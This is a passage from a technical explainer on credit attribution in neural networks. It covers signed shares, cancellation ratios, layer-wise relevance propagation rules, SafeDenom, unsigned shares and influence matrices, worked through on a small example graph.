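The denominator is the net total, which is the node's pre-activation if there are no biases or error nodes. The earlier shares of y (125% for f, −50% for g and 25% for x2) are signed shares of a net total of 4.

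### Passing credit backward

The analyst can find the shares of the inputs x1 and x2 by applying the same rule one layer at a time. The analyst first sets the target's credit equal to its value, then divides each node's credit among its sources in proportion to their signed shares. If a source feeds several nodes, its credit is the sum of the amounts from each.

Without biases, this procedure gives exactly the path contributions defined earlier. Take a path from a source $s$ through nodes $n_1, \dots, n_k$ to the target $t$. The credit that arrives along it is the target's value multiplied by the signed share at every step:

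$$h_t \cdot \frac{a_{n_k}\, w_{n_k\to t}}{h_t} \cdot \frac{a_{n_{k-1}}\, w_{n_{k-1}\to n_k}}{h_{n_k}} \cdots \frac{a_s\, w_{s\to n_1}}{h_{n_1}}$$

An active ReLU passes its pre-activation on unchanged, so $a_n = h_n$ at every node along the path. Each activation in a numerator then cancels the denominator of the next fraction, which leaves

$$a_s\, w_{s\to n_1}\, w_{n_1\to n_2} \cdots w_{n_k\to t}$$

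This is the path contribution. An inactive feature contributes nothing to later nodes, so it receives no credit to pass on.

In the example, f receives 5 units of credit. The value of f is 2, so x1 has a share of 6/2 = 300% and receives +15, while x2 has a share of −4/2 = −200% and receives −10. Of the −2 units at g, x1 receives 25%, or −0.5, and x2 receives 75%, or −1.5. Adding the direct edge from x2 gives totals of 14.5 for x1 and −10.5 for x2. These are 362.5% and −262.5% of y, the same shares that integrated gradients gave with a reference of zero.

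When a node has a bias, the divisor can include or exclude it. Suppose f were ReLU(6·x1 − 5·x2 + 1), which still equals 2. Including the bias means dividing by 2, which gives x1 a share of 300%, x2 a share of −250% and the bias 50%. The path contributions from the inputs are then correct, at +15 and −12.5, but 2.5 units of credit stop at the bias. Excluding the bias means dividing by the inputs' total, 6 − 5 = 1, which sends all the credit to the inputs but doubles both path contributions, to +30 and −25.

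### Why the percentages are not parts of a whole

A signed share of 125% means that f's contribution to y is 1.25 times y. If everything else stayed fixed, deleting that contribution would lower y by 125%, from 4 to −1. The 362.5% share for x1 has the same meaning in a version of the network where f and g stay switched on.

Signed shares sum to 100%, but a single share can exceed 100%, and adding a member to a group can shrink the group's share. For example, f alone has 125%, while f and g together have 75%. A share can also change even if the contribution it represents stays the same. The next table keeps the contributions of f and x2 at +5 and +1 and varies only g's.

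| Contribution of g | Value of y | Signed share of f | Cancellation ratio at y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 125% | 2 |
| −5 | 1 | 500% | 11 |
| −5.9 | 0.1 | 5,000% | 119 |
| −6.1 | −0.1 | −5,000% | 121 |

As the net total y nears zero, f's share grows without limit, and when y crosses zero the share changes sign. At zero it is undefined. Averaging signed shares over many prompts is therefore risky, because a few prompts with a net total near zero can dominate the average. Averaging the contributions first and dividing afterwards avoids this, unless the average total is close to zero.

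### The cancellation ratio

The last column of the table measures how much the contributions to a node oppose each other. The cancellation ratio is the absolute total divided by the size of the net total:

$$C = \frac{\sum_j |r_j|}{\left|\sum_j r_j\right|}$$

The ratio $C$ is 1 when all contributions have the same sign. The absolute values of the signed shares add up to $C$. The positive shares sum to $(C+1)/2$ and the negative shares to $-(C-1)/2$. At f, the ratio is 10/2 = 5, which gives the 300% and −200% found above. At g it is 1, so g's inputs have ordinary shares of 25% and 75%.

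The ratio therefore limits how much one backward step can amplify credit. A node with credit $R$ passes on positive and negative amounts whose sizes total $C\,|R|$. These factors multiply across layers. With ratios of 2 at y and 5 at f, the sizes of the path contributions in the example could total up to ten times the size of y. They total 28, or seven times y, because only the credit that passes through f grows fivefold. If every node in a ten-layer network had a ratio of 5, the total would be almost ten million times the output. Large ratios are common in language models. Oskin found that opposing contributions in one model amounted to twenty times the net total at the median.

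Amplification is not always a sign of error. Suppose x2 contributed −5.99 to f instead of −4. The value of f would fall to 0.01, and x1's share of it would be 60,000%. But f's credit would also fall, to 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025, and 60,000% of that is still 15. In the exact procedure, a node with a tiny value also has tiny credit, which offsets the large shares assigned to its inputs.

Dividing by a small net total inflates edge attributions when the node's credit does not shrink along with the total. This can happen in attention because the softmax turns even a score of zero into a positive weight. A method can therefore assign a position substantial credit for its weight and then divide that credit by a score close to zero. The same problem can arise when a method leaves out biases, since a neuron may be strongly active because of its bias while the contributions from its inputs nearly cancel.

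### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The best-known family of methods for passing credit backward is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed to show which pixels made an image classifier choose a label. Their word for credit is relevance. The central requirement is conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer $l$ must add up to the output:

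$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f(x)$$

Conservation is a weak requirement by itself. Bach and colleagues show that a rule can satisfy it while giving every input the same sign as the output, so that evidence against a label counts as evidence for it. Their basic rule avoids this by using signed shares. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is $j$'s pre-activation including its bias $b_j$, then $i$ receives

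$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Together the inputs receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, and the bias absorbs the rest. Because $z_j$ can be close to zero, the relevance sent to a single input has no upper limit. The epsilon rule fixes this by pushing the denominator away from zero by a small constant $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

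At zero, the rule counts the sign as positive. However, the rule now loses some relevance. Without a bias, a neuron passes on only the fraction $|z_j|/(|z_j|+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a neuron whose value is 100 passes on 99% of its relevance, and one whose value is 0.01 passes on about 1%. The same constant can therefore have a negligible effect in one layer and a drastic effect in another, depending on the scale of the activations. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all the relevance. They also propose a rule that normalises positive and negative contributions separately and needs no such constant.

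*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes relevance propagation as a game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the inputs. In this game, $\varepsilon$ is an option to stop early, and the leak is the relevance that stops before reaching an input.

### Conservation in transformers

The proof above requires every step to be linear once the active features are known, but attention heads and normalisation layers are not linear. An attention head multiplies attention weights by the values it copies, and both depend on the input. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to both, for a total of 12. Doubling the input to a normalisation layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so multiplying inputs by gradients gives amounts that sum to roughly zero rather than to the output.

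*XAI for Transformers* (2022) restores conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, as later attribution graphs do. This makes each layer linear for the given input, so the basic rule applies. The approach, known as CP-LRP, sends all the credit through the copied values and none through the choice of where to attend.

AttnLRP, which the previous section used to show how raw logits can reverse a ranking, is also meant to explain that choice. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes AttnLRP as splitting the credit between the attention weights and the values, then using a first-order Taylor expansion to carry the weights' part back through the softmax. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules to score individual tokens. Like Bach and colleagues,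 it justifies adding the epsilon rule on the grounds that the denominator may approach zero.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but *HiLRP* (2026) measured a large loss on vision transformers, where AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. One likely reason is that attention weights are positive even when all the scores are zero, so the scores cannot account for the whole weight. AttnLRP was better at locating the relevant part of the image on one model, but *HiLRP* still chose CP-LRP as its default because AttnLRP's output is no longer a decomposition of the logit.

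A loss of this size changes the percentages an analyst reports, depending on the total they divide by. If the credit that reaches the inputs adds up to 0.29 of the logit, an image patch credited with 10% of the logit has 34% of the credit that reaches the inputs. Both percentages are signed shares, and a reader needs to know which total was used.

### Relevance rules in circuit analysis

Circuit researchers have adopted these rules mainly to estimate effects better. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Its rules freeze attention weights and normalisation, treat the smooth activation functions in MLPs as constant multipliers, and halve the credit where two input-dependent quantities are multiplied together. This halving avoids the double counting described above.

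Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap places. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects of actual patching rose from 0.006 with ordinary attribution patching to 0.956. This is strong evidence that the modified backward pass finds the components that matter, but weaker evidence for reading the scores as shares, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Dividing by the net total also does not explain the improvement. As they note, the basic rule gives the same result in a linear layer as multiplying inputs by gradients, so the gain must come from how the method treats the other layers.

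Arora and colleagues use RelP to build their neuron graphs. They state that, under its rules, the products of activations and their gradients in any layer's residual stream sum exactly to the logit. They also prune relative to the net total, by default keeping only neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits. Because the target is a sum of raw logits, adding a constant to every logit also changes this threshold.

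Exact conservation also does little to constrain where the credit goes. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that most of the credit for a neuron's activation went to the token that marks the beginning of the text. They exclude this token when they describe what a neuron responds to, so the remaining tokens' credit no longer adds up to the neuron's activation.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation to graphs of what changes when a language model learns to reason at length. The nodes are features that capture the difference between the MLPs before and after this training, and the credit between them passes through the original MLPs. The graphs linked the word "Wait" to two kinds of features. Removing about 5,600 such features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens.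 But Hu and colleagues chose those features by the words they promote and the positions where they are active, so the experiment supports the general picture in the graphs but does not test the size of any share.

### SafeDenom

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, is especially exposed to small denominators. It gives a head credit for its attention weights and then divides that credit among the components behind the scores, and it drops all biases. To keep the credit from exploding, it replaces the net total with a quantity called SafeDenom:

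$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\ \beta\sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

The denominator keeps the sign of the net total, but its absolute value cannot fall below $\beta$ times the absolute total. Chen and colleagues set $\beta = 0.8$. This floor scales with the contributions, so its effect, unlike that of $\varepsilon$, does not depend on the scale of the activations. The absolute values of the shares at any node add up to at most $1/\beta$, which is 125% for $\beta = 0.8$.

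Chen and colleagues present the floor as protection for cases where contributions nearly cancel. At 0.8, however, it takes effect whenever the cancellation ratio is above 1.25, which happens when the opposing contributions total more than one ninth of those on the larger side.

At f, the contributions are +6 and −4. The net total is 2 and the absolute total is 10, so SafeDenom is 8. The shares of x1 and x2 shrink from 300% and −200% to 75% and −50%, so only a quarter of f's credit reaches them. At g, where nothing cancels, the denominator stays at 4. The next table compares the three rules, each of which starts from the direct contributions to y and applies its denominator at f and g.

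| Rule | Denominator at f | Final credit of x1 | Final credit of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 14.5 | −10.5 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 3 | 9.6 | −6.87 | 2.73 |
| SafeDenom, with β = 0.8 | 8 | 3.25 | −3 | 0.25 |

With SafeDenom, x1 receives 3.75 through f and −0.5 through g, while x2 receives −2.5 through f, −1.5 through g and +1 directly. These credits sum to 0.25, although y is 4. Chen and colleagues say that credit is "conserved up to the soft floor", but here the floor removes 94% of the total.

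The trade-off worsens with depth. In a ten-layer network where every node has a cancellation ratio of 5, SafeDenom limits the growth in the total size of the credit to a factor of about 9, instead of almost ten million. But each layer passes on only a quarter of the signed sum, so about one millionth of the original sum reaches the inputs.

SafeDenom also leaves one discontinuity. If the contributions to an attention score change from 6 and −5.99 to 6 and −6.01, the shares switch from about 63% and −62% to −62% and 63%. The shares stay moderate in size, but a tiny change in one contribution reverses both signs.

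The floor clearly improves the ranking of input tokens. Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$ on 15 short prompts and repeated their test of blanking out tokens in order of relevance. Without a floor, the rankings passed on 53% of prompts, about the rate expected by chance. With every $\beta$ they tried from 0.2 to 2, the rankings passed on all 15. This shows that UNPACK needs some floor, but the test cannot identify the right one, because the rankings pass equally well with very different denominators. From $\beta = 1$ upwards, the floor always applies and the net total supplies only the sign. The results are therefore little evidence of which percentages are correct.

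### Dividing the final credit by its positive part

Dividing by the net total again after SafeDenom would make the problem worse. The surviving credit in the example sums to 0.25, so x1 would have a share of 1,300% and x2 a share of −1,200%. Chen and colleagues instead add up the credit at each token, keep its sign, and divide by the total positive credit. That total is 3.25 here, which gives x1 100% and x2 −92%. Applied to the exact credit of 14.5 and −10.5, the same readout gives 100% and −72%.

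The shares of the tokens that support the target now sum to 100%, so none of them can exceed 100%. Negative shares still have no lower limit. A score of −92% means that x2's credit against the target is 92% as large as the combined credit of all the supporting tokens. The score is not a fraction of the logit.

Propagation rules disagree considerably under this readout. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues explained the logit of the repeated name minus that of the correct one. The second mention of the repeated name should receive little credit, because the circuit uses it to suppress that name. With the same model, prompts and final denominator, its share was 2.1% with AttnLRP, 7.3% with UNPACK and 26.2% with CP-LRP. All three rules gave the first mention a larger share, at 43.7%, 22.2% and 51.9% respectively. They therefore agree on the pattern of suppression but not on its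 size, and Chen and colleagues say there is no ground truth to show which figure is right.

### Proportion mediated

Statisticians face the same problem in causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. In the simplest linear model, $x$ changes a mediator by $a$, the mediator changes the outcome by $b$, and $x$ also has a direct effect $c'$. The indirect effect is the product $ab$, just as a path contribution is a product of weights. The proportion mediated is its signed share of the total effect:

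$$\frac{ab}{ab + c'}$$

When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the larger one exceeds 100% of the total. *Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale*, a psychological study, reports a direct effect of +0.21 and an indirect effect of −0.07, which are 150% and −50% of the total of 0.14. The cancellation ratio is 2, the same as at y. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, parents' self-efficacy has a direct effect of −0.18 and an indirect effect of +0.20 on one measure of their children's well-being. The total is 0.02, so the indirect effect is 1,000% of it. The study calls it problematic to estimate the amount mediated in such a case, but still concludes that mediation occurred, because the indirect effect was statistically significant on its own.

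Signed shares are easier to interpret when opposing effects are small compared with the total. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* reports two indirect effects at 26.8% and −25.5% of the total effect. These nearly cancel, but a large direct effect keeps the total well away from zero. The cancellation ratio is about 1.5, and the percentages fairly represent two modest, opposing effects.

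Mediation studies estimate their effects from samples, so chance variation in a small total adds to the instability. The paper on *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, notes that the proportion is unreliable unless the sample is large. Contributions in a neural network on a fixed prompt have no sampling error, but they can still have opposing signs, which is a problem at any sample size. The paper describes the proportion as uninterpretable when the effects differ in sign, and the software calculates it only when they all have the same sign. In the example graph, the same check would allow shares at g but not at f or y.

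## Dividing by absolute values or positive parts

Refusing to give a percentage whenever effects differ in sign would leave large parts of many attribution graphs blank. Circuit researchers often drop the signs instead. Ameisen and colleagues allow two ways of doing this. One replaces every contribution with its absolute value, and the other sets negative contributions to zero. Either way, they then rescale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. If the contributions to a node are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the share of contribution $i$ is

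$$u_i = \frac{|r_i|}{\sum_j |r_j|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_i = \frac{\max(r_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(r_j, 0)}$$

Both kinds of share lie between 0 and 100%, so their products along a path do too. The next table compares the two kinds with signed shares in the example graph.

| Edge | Contribution | Signed share | Share of absolute total | Share of positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f→y | +5 | 125% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
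| g→y | −2 | −50% | 25% | 0% |
| x2→y | +1 | 25% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| x1→f | +6 | 300% | 60% | 100% |
| x2→f | −4 | −200% | 40% | 0% |
| x1→g | +1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| x2→g | +3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

At g, where nothing cancels, all three methods agree. Elsewhere they differ enough to change which input looks more important. When we multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths from each input, absolute values give x1 43.75% and x2 56.25%, while positive parts give x1 83.3% and x2 16.7%.

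The path contributions explain the reversal. The net effect of x1 is to raise y by 14.5, and that of x2 is to lower it by 10.5. Under absolute values, x2's share is 56.25%, of which 43.75 points come from the paths through f and g, both of which lower y. The positive-part method discards those two paths and keeps only the direct edge, so x2 appears to raise y slightly even though its net effect is to lower it.

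### What absolute values keep

An absolute share is the size of the signed share divided by the cancellation ratio, so f's absolute share is 125% / 2 = 62.5%. Dividing by the ratio removes the instability that signed shares have when the net total is near zero. Changing g's contribution to y from −5.9 to −6.1 made f's signed share jump from 5,000% to −5,000%, but f's absolute share only falls from 42.0% to 41.3%.

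An analyst can easily keep the sign with each share by reporting +62.5% for f, −25% for g and +12.5% for x2. SafeDenom with β = 1 gives the same numbers. They sum to 50%, which is 1 divided by the cancellation ratio, so a reader can recover the signed shares by dividing each number by this sum. If the analyst reports only the sizes, the reader can't tell support from opposition.

The missing sign can mislead when a graph has several outputs. Ameisen and colleagues traced how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. With absolute values, those negative edges count towards the features' share of the "football" logit as if they had promoted it. Reversing a logit difference also leaves absolute shares unchanged, so the percentages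 for why the model chose Mary over John are the same as those for why it would choose John over Mary.

Choosing edges by absolute value alone has a similar drawback. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the resulting circuits often misrepresent the model's behaviour, and it reserves a fixed proportion of the circuit for the most positive edges.

Absolute shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the network. Suppose f were really two features, one contributing +8 to y and the other −3. Their combined signed share would still be 125%, but the absolute total would rise from 8 to 14. The pair's absolute share would be 78.6% instead of 62.5%, and g's would drop from 25% to 14.3% although g had not changed. Dividing by positive parts has the same problem, since x2's share would fall from 16.7% to 11.1%.

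Ameisen and colleagues often merge similar features into groups called supernodes, and they generally want the members of a group to affect later nodes in the same direction. This rule is sensible for shares too, because merging contributions of the same sign leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged. If the signs differ, merging before taking absolute values would hide the opposing effects.

The order of merging and taking absolute values can affect the result. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, first merges nodes across positions and then divides the absolute value of each edge by the absolute total plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. If merging adds signed contributions, an edge that is strongly positive at one position and strongly negative at another can end up with almost no share.

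The constant does less harm here than in the epsilon rule, because the absolute total is near zero only if every input is near zero. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode uses a floor of $10^{-8}$ on the total instead of adding a constant, so the shares at ordinary nodes still sum to exactly 1. Nodes without inputs, such as error nodes, pass nothing further back.

### What positive parts keep

A positive share is easy to interpret at a single node, where it is the source's fraction of everything that pushed the node up. If an analyst wants to know which features supported Mary, f's 83.3% is a reasonable answer.

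However, the positive share ignores the size of negative contributions. As g's contribution went from −2 to −5.9, y fell from 4 to 0.1, but f's positive share stayed at 83.3%. From the share alone, a reader could not tell a large output from one that negative contributions had nearly cancelled.

The method also needs at least one positive contribution. An active feature without a bias always has one, because its inputs sum to a positive number. A logit might have no positive contributions, in which case its positive shares are undefined.

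One way to recover the opposition is to draw a second graph for the reversed target. If y is the Mary logit minus the John logit, the contributions to John minus Mary are −5, +2 and −1. Only g's contribution is positive, so g gets 100%, and its inputs x1 and x2 get 25% and 75%. The second graph shows that g lowers y, but both graphs omit the second-largest path in the network, which runs from x2 through f and lowers y by 10. The first graph omits it because the edge x2→f is negative, and the second because the edge f→y is negative.

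### An inhibitor of an inhibitor

A component can also raise an output by suppressing something that lowers it. In the IOI circuit, for example, some heads make the correct name less likely, so a component that weakened them would help the model produce that name.

The example graph has no path of this kind, so suppose it also has a third input, x3, which has activation 1 and contributes −2 to g. To keep g at 4, let x2 contribute +5 instead of +3. The path from x3 through g then contributes (−2) × (−0.5) = +1 to y, as much as the direct edge from x2.

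With absolute values, g has 25% of y and x3 has 2/8 = 25% of g, so x3 gets 6.25%. It stays in the graph, but the graph doesn't show that it helped. A reader who sees only that x3 acts on y through g, and knows that g opposes Mary, might well conclude that x3 opposes her too. With positive parts, x3 gets nothing. The method discards both x3→g and g→y, so it would miss x3 even if one of these edges were positive.

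An analyst who kept the sign of each edge could work out a path's sign by hand, since two negative edges in a row make a positive path. But many paths can connect the same two nodes, and the total is the sum of their unsigned shares. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution in general handles inhibition poorly.

### Closeness to the sum

Ferrando and Voita avoid negative shares in a different way. In their graphs, a node is a whole vector $v$ in the residual stream, which is the sum of the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ arriving along its edges. They take their scoring rule from ALTI, an earlier method, which gives an edge more credit the closer its vector is to the sum:

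$$\text{proximity}(z_j, v) = \max\big(\|v\|_1 - \|z_j - v\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

The $L_1$ norm, written $\|\cdot\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The proximity of $z_j$ to $v$ is highest when $z_j$ equals $v$, and it is zero unless $z_j$ is closer to $v$ than the zero vector is. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives the shares.

If the contributions are single numbers, say 3 and −1, their sum is 2. The first is 1 away from the sum, so its proximity is 2 − 1 = 1. The second is 3 away, more than the sum itself, so its proximity is zero and the first gets all the credit. If the contributions are instead 5 and −3, the sum is still 2, but they are 3 and 5 away from it. Both proximities are then zero, and the shares are 0/0, which is undefined.

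Under this rule, a larger contribution receives more credit until it equals the sum, then less, and a contribution of twice the sum or more receives none. When there is one positive and one negative contribution, the shares are undefined if the cancellation ratio is 3 or higher. In the example graph, the rule gives f, g and x2 shares of 75%, 0% and 25% at y, but the shares at f are undefined because its inputs of +6 and −4 have a cancellation ratio of 5.

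Real nodes are less likely to cause this problem because their vectors have hundreds of entries. Before the formula takes the maximum, the score is a sum of one-number scores, one for each entry, so some entries can offset others where the vector overshoots. One of the incoming vectors is the residual stream from just before the block, which is often close to the new sum, so all the scores would probably be zero only if the block nearly erased that stream.

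Any software that applies the formula needs a convention for 0/0. The LM Transparency Tool (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) lets users trace these routes through a model interactively. Ferrando and Voita's procedure follows only edges whose share exceeds a threshold, so treating 0/0 as zero would end the trace at the node where the inputs cancel most. Giving every input an equal share would continue the trace, but with no evidence for the edges it followed.

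The threshold also alters the shares. Ferrando and Voita split the attention block's output by head and source position, drop the pieces below the threshold, rescale the rest, and only then add up the heads that connect the same two positions. With a threshold of 3%, five heads that each carry 2% from the same word would all be dropped, although together they carry 10%. Ferrando and Voita report noticing no significant differences from this order of steps. They also caution that an MLP generally scores higher than an attention head partly because they leave the MLP whole, so the scores again depend on how finely one divides the network.

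Another limitation, noted by Chen and colleagues, is that the resulting token scores are never negative and do not depend on the target token. The rule compares each vector with the whole sum, which is the same whether the target is Mary or John. A vector that raises Mary's logit can therefore score zero if it points away from the rest of the stream, and a vector that favours John can score highly.

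Projection is an alternative that keeps the sign. Cunningham (2026) measures how much a token contributes to the output of an attention head by multiplying its attention weight, the relative magnitude of its value vector and how well that vector aligns with the output. A token with a large attention weight can thus contribute little if its value vector is short or points elsewhere. If magnitude is relative to the length of the output $o$, the measure for a token with attention weight $\alpha_i$ and value vector $v_i$ is

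$$\frac{\alpha_i\, v_i \cdot o}{\|o\|^2}$$

These numbers sum to 1. For the contributions 5 and −3, they are 250% and −150%, the signed shares of the net total. Projection therefore gives an answer where proximity fails, but the percentages again grow without limit as the output approaches zero. Chen and colleagues use the same projection to divide a head's credit among positions, and they limit the growth with SafeDenom.

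### Separate totals for each sign

Relevance propagation has its own way to bound the shares while keeping their signs. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues introduced, divides the positive contributions by the positive total and the negative contributions by the negative total. If $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the contribution from $i$ to $j$, then $i$ receives

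$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} \;-\; \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The rule adds each bias to the total that matches its sign, and the bias absorbs its share of the credit. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term disappears, leaving the positive-part method. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that image researchers arrived at this positive-only rule twice, as the $z^+$ rule of Deep Taylor decomposition and as Excitation Backprop.

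With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive shares at a node always sum to 200% and the negative shares to −100%, however large or small the contributions are. At y, f gets 166.7%, x2 gets 33.3% and g gets −100%. If g contributed −0.01 instead of −2, it would still get −100%, because it would still be the only negative input. Implementations add a stabilising constant to each total. With the 0.5 that *Playing the Network Backward* uses by default, a contribution of −0.01 would get only about −2%, but the result would depend on the scale of the activations, as with the epsilon rule.

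The condition α − β = 1 is meant to make the credit sum to the output, but it does so only at nodes with inputs of both signs. In the original example, g receives −4 units of credit from y. Both of g's inputs are positive, so the first term assigns them 200% of that credit and the second term subtracts nothing. They receive −8 in total instead of −4. Summed over all paths, x1 receives +11.33 and x2 receives −11.33, so the total credit is zero although y is 4.

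The rule does give the inhibitor of an inhibitor the correct sign. In the version of the graph with x3, g again has −4 units of credit, and x3, as its only negative input, receives −100% of that, or +4, although the path contribution is only +1. Unlike in the example without x3, g has inputs of both signs and passes on exactly the credit it received.

*Playing the Network Backward* tested the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 on a vision transformer, an image classifier built like the language models above. The rule's attribution maps were among the least affected by small changes to the image of all the methods tested. But when the experimenters replaced all the trained weights with random ones, its maps also resembled the originals more than any other method's did, with a rank correlation of 0.454. Part of the maps' stability may therefore come from the image and the architecture, and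 a share that persists when the weights are randomised is weak evidence about what the network learned.

The same experiments varied how evenly the rule divides credit by raising each contribution to the power $1/\tau$ before normalising. Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the shares unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the largest contributions. For example, positive contributions of 5 and 1 get shares of 83.3% and 16.7% at $\tau = 1$, but 96.2% and 3.8% at $\tau = 0.5$. In one series of tests, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.3 raised a score for how much of the credit fell on the labelled object from 0.461 to 0.723. However, the settings chosen for this score did worse than established relevance rules in tests that altered pixels, so agreement with human outlines is a poor guide to which percentages are correct.

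### Counting negative weights along a path

*Playing the Network Backward* also describes a way to keep support and opposition apart without losing any path. Each node carries two non-negative amounts, $a^+$ for support and $a^-$ for opposition, whose difference is its activation. A positive weight passes each amount on in its own role, while a negative weight swaps them. If $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the weight from $i$ to $j$, then

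$$z_j^{+} = \sum_i \left( w_{ij}^{+}a_i^{+} + w_{ij}^{-}a_i^{-} \right), \qquad z_j^{-} = \sum_i \left( w_{ij}^{+}a_i^{-} + w_{ij}^{-}a_i^{+} \right)$$

The difference $z_j^+ - z_j^-$ is the ordinary pre-activation. If it is positive, the node passes both amounts on; otherwise it sets both to zero. The paper proves that a path from a positive input contributes to the support total if it crosses an even number of negative weights, and to the opposition total if it crosses an odd number. Whether this number is even or odd is called the path's parity.

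In the original example, f has 6 units of support and 4 of opposition, and g has 4 units of support and no opposition. The support for y is 2.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 16. The opposition is 2.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, and the difference is 4, as it should be. In the version with x3, the path through g crosses two negative weights, so its +1 raises the support total to 17. The opposition rises to 13 because x2 now contributes more to g.

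The paper also expresses this calculation as a two-player game, in which a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The probability of each move is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all incoming weights. The weights into y are 2.5, −0.5 and 1, so a player at y moves to f with probability 62.5%, to g with 12.5% and to x2 with 25%. These probabilities are unsigned shares of weights rather than of contributions, so only the figure for f matches the earlier table.

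Unlike the unsigned methods above, the game multiplies the normalised values by the totals it divided by. The path from x1 through f has a probability of 62.5% × 60% = 37.5%. The two totals are 4 and 10, so the path's contribution is exactly 0.375 × 4 × 10 = 15. Normalising at each node therefore introduces no error if the analyst keeps the totals and the signs.

An analyst who wants to report bounded shares could divide each input's support and opposition by 28, the total of both across the inputs. This gives x1 53.6% as support and 1.8% as opposition, and x2 3.6% as support and 41.1% as opposition. Dividing by absolute values ranked x2 above x1 because that method renormalises at every node. It gave the path from x1 through f only 37.5% of the credit, even though that path carries more than all the others combined.

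## Following shares through the whole graph

Ameisen and colleagues renormalise at every node anyway, because they use the shares for a different purpose, which is to decide which nodes to discard from graphs too large to read in full. They score each node by its influence, which is the sum, over all paths from the node to the output, of the product of the unsigned shares along each path. The previous section calculated this path by path for x1 and x2, but one matrix calculation gives the influence of every node at once.

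### The influence matrix

Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per target and one column per source, where $A_{ts}$ is the unsigned share of source $s$ among the inputs of $t$. (The edge weight $A_{s\to t}$ in earlier sections was a contribution, whereas the entries here are shares.) With the nodes in the order y, f, g, x1, x2, dividing by absolute totals gives

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.625 & 0.25 & 0 & 0.125 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

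The rows of y, f and g sum to 1. The rows of x1 and x2 are zero because nothing feeds them.

$A$ covers paths with one edge. Its square covers paths with two, because each entry of $A^2$ multiplies the shares of two successive edges and adds up the results over every possible middle node. In the same way, $A^k$ covers paths with $k$ edges. The influence matrix $B$ adds them all together:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

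To derive the closed form, let $S = I + A + A^2 + \cdots$. In the product $(I-A)S$, every term except $I$ cancels, so $S$ is the inverse of $I-A$. Subtracting $I$ from $S$ removes the paths of length zero from each node to itself.

This series ends after a finite number of terms, so its terms do not need to shrink for it to converge. Edges only run from earlier nodes to later ones, so no path can go on for ever. A blog post, *One Nonlinearity Left*, confirms this on a toy network with 8 layers and 306 active nodes, where the eighth power of $A$ was exactly zero. In the example graph, $A^3$ is zero, and the row of $B$ for y is as follows.

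| Node | Paths with one edge | Paths with two edges | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| g | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| x2 | 0.125 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.875 | 1.875 |

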